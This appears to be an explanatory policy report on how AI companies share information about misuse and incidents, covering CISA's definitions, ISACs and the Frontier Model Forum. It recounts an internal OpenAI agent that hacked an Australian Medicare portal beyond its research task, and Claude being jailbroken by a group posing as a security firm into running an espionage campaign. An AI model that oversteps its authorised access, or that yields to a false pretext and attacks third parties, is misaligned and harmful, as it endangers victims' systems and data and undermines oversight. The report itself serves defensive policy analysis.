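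The existing ISACs seem the best place to start, because they have the members and agreements that a new center would need years to build. Someone would still need to carry warnings from one industry to another. CISA is the obvious candidate, since JCDC already brings together companies from different industries, but it would need enough analysts who understand AI. An AI-ISAC would be most useful if it supplied that expertise to the existing centers without requiring companies to file the same report again.

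## Whether the sharing model fits misuse of AI

A center that used CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident to decide which events to handle would leave out most AI misuse. The definition covers events that endanger an AI system, a system it enables or creates, or the information on either, and most misuse endangers something else.

### Three cases outside the definition

Suppose a customer of an AI company uses its model to break into a manufacturer's network. The network isn't an AI system, and the model still works as well as it did before, so the event falls outside the definition. It may meet the definition if the customer used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, because this arguably compromised the model's integrity. Whether the AI company has an incident to report would then depend on how the attacker worded the request, even though the harm to the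 manufacturer is the same either way.

A customer's request for help with a biological weapon is further from the definition, because no computer system is in danger and the playbook leaves risks to human life to other procedures. A jailbreak might again qualify, but the report would then be about a flaw in the model, and the customer's interest in a weapon would be a side detail.

In the remaining case, a company's own agent enters someone else's system without being told to. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards typical of public models was researching medical spending, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public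 data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics and the agent saw no individual's medical records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

The breach endangered a government portal, so it would count under CISA's definition only if "enabled" covered every system an agent can reach. It fits more easily under Raunak and Cihon's category of AI-induced incidents, or under the October 2026 guidance on agents that act without instructions.

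The playbook gives companies another way to report such cases. Its list of information to share early includes malicious activity against "others", so an AI company could use that heading to warn CISA about the customer attacking the manufacturer. The heading also fits someone seeking a weapon, though CISA's cyber analysts may not be the right people to assess the danger. It fits the Medicare agent poorly, since software that overreached on a research task is hard to call "malicious".

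### The delay in the Medicare case

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Information Age reported from documents tabled in parliament that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

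The email described a "security vulnerability" that let a model run instructions on the server without an account or password. It also said that the model had read internal files and created a test file. But an inbox for vulnerability reports mostly gets news of flaws that someone might exploit, so staff may not have expected a report of a completed break-in.

The email came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented what had happened, and a better sharing procedure would not have shortened that period. It could have shortened the next 29 days, and the nine days the news took to reach senior officials. OpenAI and Australia's cyber agency had both contributed to CISA's playbook, yet the warning went to a public inbox. Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized, described the breach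 as "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to work with Australia on disclosure practices.

### What an AI company has to share

A network defender can send out an address or a file's hash, and other defenders can block it within minutes. An AI company mostly holds conversations and account records, which are useful to different people:

| Information | Another AI company | The intended victim | A government agency | Cyber threat indicator? |
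|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's server address or malware hash | Can search its own records | Can block it | Can link it to other cases | Yes |
| Jailbreak prompt | Can test it on its own models | Little use, unless it runs an AI product | Can warn other developers | Probably |
| Prompts and outputs from a network attack | Can look for similar requests | Can see which machines to check | Can study the method and find other targets | Probably, if they describe a method of attack |
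| Customer's account details | Can look for the same customer | Little use | Can investigate the person | Uncertain |
| Prompts about a biological weapon | Can look for similar requests | Often nobody identifiable yet | Can investigate the person | Probably not |
| Finding that a model has a dangerous ability | Can test its own models | Little use | Can prepare defenses | Probably not |

The answers in the last column are uncertain because the 2015 Act doesn't mention AI. The Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance on the Act in November 2025 without mentioning AI either. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance and two policy researchers argue in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) that this uncertainty discourages companies from sharing. They want Congress to protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such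 as unusual patterns of queries.

Account details raise the hardest privacy problem. The 2015 Act lets a company share personal information that relates to a threat, but it can be hard to tell whether a customer is a threat, because a professional security tester asks a model many of the same questions as an attacker. Mistakes can also do more harm than in ordinary threat sharing, where a wrong file hash leads other companies to block a harmless file. If an AI company shares the wrong name, an innocent customer may face an investigation or lose access to several AI services at once.

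Rebecca Hersman, a policy researcher at GovAI and former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, would leave such details out. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recommends that companies share suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and outputs, and evidence of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Withholding these would protect customers, but it would also remove the details that another AI company could most easily use to find the same person.

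Trade secrets are another obstacle. A company may have to reveal how its monitoring works to explain how it detected misuse, and those details would interest both competitors and attackers. The 2015 Act's protection for trade secrets doesn't help when the recipient is a competitor.

The Act's antitrust protection covers only cyber threat information, and Hersman points out that leading AI developers can raise antitrust concerns when they appear to pool information for mutual benefit. A central body that holds anonymized data would reduce that risk. Export controls pose a more serious risk when the information concerns biological or other weapons. A detailed warning may contain information that a company cannot legally share, and a violation can bring criminal liability, so the safest course for the company is to say nothing.

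### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse of the company's models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was a security firm testing defenses. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

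Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring. It banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* describes. It also built new classifiers (programs that flag suspicious use). So the company did much of what the playbook encourages, although the break-ins fell outside CISA's definition.

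The public report disappointed many security practitioners. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, told CyberScoop that it contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were all "off-the-shelf". He also thought outsiders had little way to check its claims. An information security consultant who goes by "Kostas T" made the same complaint about indicators in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Others doubted the attack's autonomy. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get more out of AI models than everyone else can.

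The doubts about autonomy are less convincing since CISA's November 2026 alert on AI agents. The complaint about indicators is stronger, because a company that had not heard from Anthropic could not use the report to search its own network for the group.

There are reasons to hold such details back for a while. SC Media, a trade publication, noted that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and that agencies coordinate before they publicly blame a government. It also thought the technical details were useful for threat modeling, in which defenders work out how someone might attack them. Anthropic may also have given victims indicators privately. If the attackers used common tools, a list of the tools' hashes might mostly have flagged legitimate testers who use them.

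Other AI companies needed different details from the case, namely the wording the group used to pose as a security firm and the way its accounts behaved. Publishing those details would help imitators, so a single public report couldn't serve both victims and competitors well. The number of cases has also grown. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a catalog entry on the campaign, now links to an Anthropic misuse report from September 2026 that contains 37 such group labels. Another company can't use a label like GTG-1002 to work out which of its own customers to look at.

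### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading AI developers have a private channel for some of this information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
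- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind them, how they work and any cyber threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or operating autonomously.

The "threats" category covers people who attack models. Someone who uses a model to attack a manufacturer fits none of the categories neatly, unless the case also reveals a jailbreak or a new hacking ability. The Forum's agreement has a gap similar to the one in CISA's definition, although it covers biological risks. Members may read the categories more broadly in practice, since the agreement lets them use shared information to profile attackers and detect misuse.

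*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that the Forum's members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve good or harmful purposes. The update gives no counts or cases, so outsiders can't tell whether members warn each other about particular customers. The Forum plans to include other leading AI developers and to build channels with governments where needed.

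The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) acknowledges that legal ambiguity about what companies may share can undermine information sharing, but it doesn't identify the laws responsible. The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal incident reports to an authority, because companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

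That distinction makes sense for exchanges among developers, but it leaves out the people who most urgently need a warning. Services Australia, the victim, was neither a member of the Forum nor OpenAI's regulator. It needed a prompt message that reached the right person.

### Arguments for and against extending the cyber model

CNAS argues for extending the existing system by comparing it with the time before the 2015 Act. In May 2000, a sharing organization for financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus then reached an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices. An AI company that sees an attack in its logs may be in a similar position today, and the legal protections and sharing centers introduced since then could help it warn others.

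In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, who come mostly from AI security companies and research institutes such as RAND, also want to build on what exists. They propose an ISAC for AI or an equivalent body, links to government through channels such as JCDC, and extensions to ATT&CK instead of a separate catalog. The main objection to this approach is that a firewall can't block a prompt, and most recipients of cyber warnings don't run models they could test a prompt on. Gekker and colleagues themselves note that AI vulnerabilities can become irrelevant within months. But this objection applies mainly to jailbreaks. If an AI company finds a list of targets in a conversation, the targets can act on a warning at once, and ISACs know how to reach them.

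Hersman thinks the cyber model works for cyber misuse but doesn't extend to weapons. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and the organizations for sharing information about them are more developed. Biological attacks are rare, and government and industry have no established way to share information about them. To judge whether a suspicious request is dangerous, a company may also need secret intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to build. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where government and industry staff with security clearances could compare such information. It would start with biological risks and have rules against using a company's reports to punish that company.

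Few people could take part in a classified fusion center. Clearances are slow and limited to US citizens, as Hersman acknowledges, so many of the employees who build safeguards would see only summaries at a lower classification level. The Frontier Model Forum already covers biological risks without a classified facility, which suggests that developers can do some of this work in the open or under ordinary confidentiality agreements. But those arrangements can't give developers access to what intelligence agencies know, which would be the most valuable thing a fusion center could offer.

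In June 2024, other policy researchers proposed a separate channel for reporting dangerous capabilities, which a developer may discover before anyone misuses them. A government coordinator would collect such findings from developers and outside researchers and pass them to agencies that could prepare defenses before the public found out. The idea comes from software security, where the finder of a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a repair. If a new model turned out to be good at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, for instance, the government and the developer could use it to fix them first. The proposal built partly on reporting requirements in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

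In 2026, Anthropic did something similar without a coordinator. It held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability and gave defenders early access. On 12 June the government forced the company to take down Mythos and a version with safeguards, and access returned on 30 June. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak that prompted it narrow. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

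An agreed channel would have given them the same facts earlier, though they might still have disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Capabilities are also harder to report than break-ins because they are a matter of degree. With a vague threshold, some companies would report every worrying test result and others almost none. Part of the channel already exists, since leading developers have voluntary agreements that let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models for national security risks. A separate system would also have to share information with the cyber one, because a single jailbreak may get a model to help with both hacking and biology.

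### How experts ranked information sharing

Information sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness in Gekker and colleagues' published lists of ways to improve AI security. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects from 1 to 5 at a workshop. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them, so one top rating counted as much as ten ratings of 4. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts. They calculated cost-effectiveness as importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

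The entry on information sharing combines three projects with quite different scores:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence on threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Better organizations for sharing, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The second-place ranking for importance came from the first project, in which the government shares information with AI companies, but warnings about misuse mostly have to go from the companies to the government. An ISAC for AI ranked seventh for importance on its own. Reporting protocols were rated slightly less important than an ISAC but scored about seven times as high for cost-effectiveness, which means that the experts expected them to take less effort, or that fewer people were already working on them, or both.

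The panel was small, and the conversion magnifies the influence of a few enthusiastic members. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security assessments, and they disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations. Their examples of recommendations that align with its services do not include information sharing, so the conflict probably matters less here than for their proposals on auditing and security testing.
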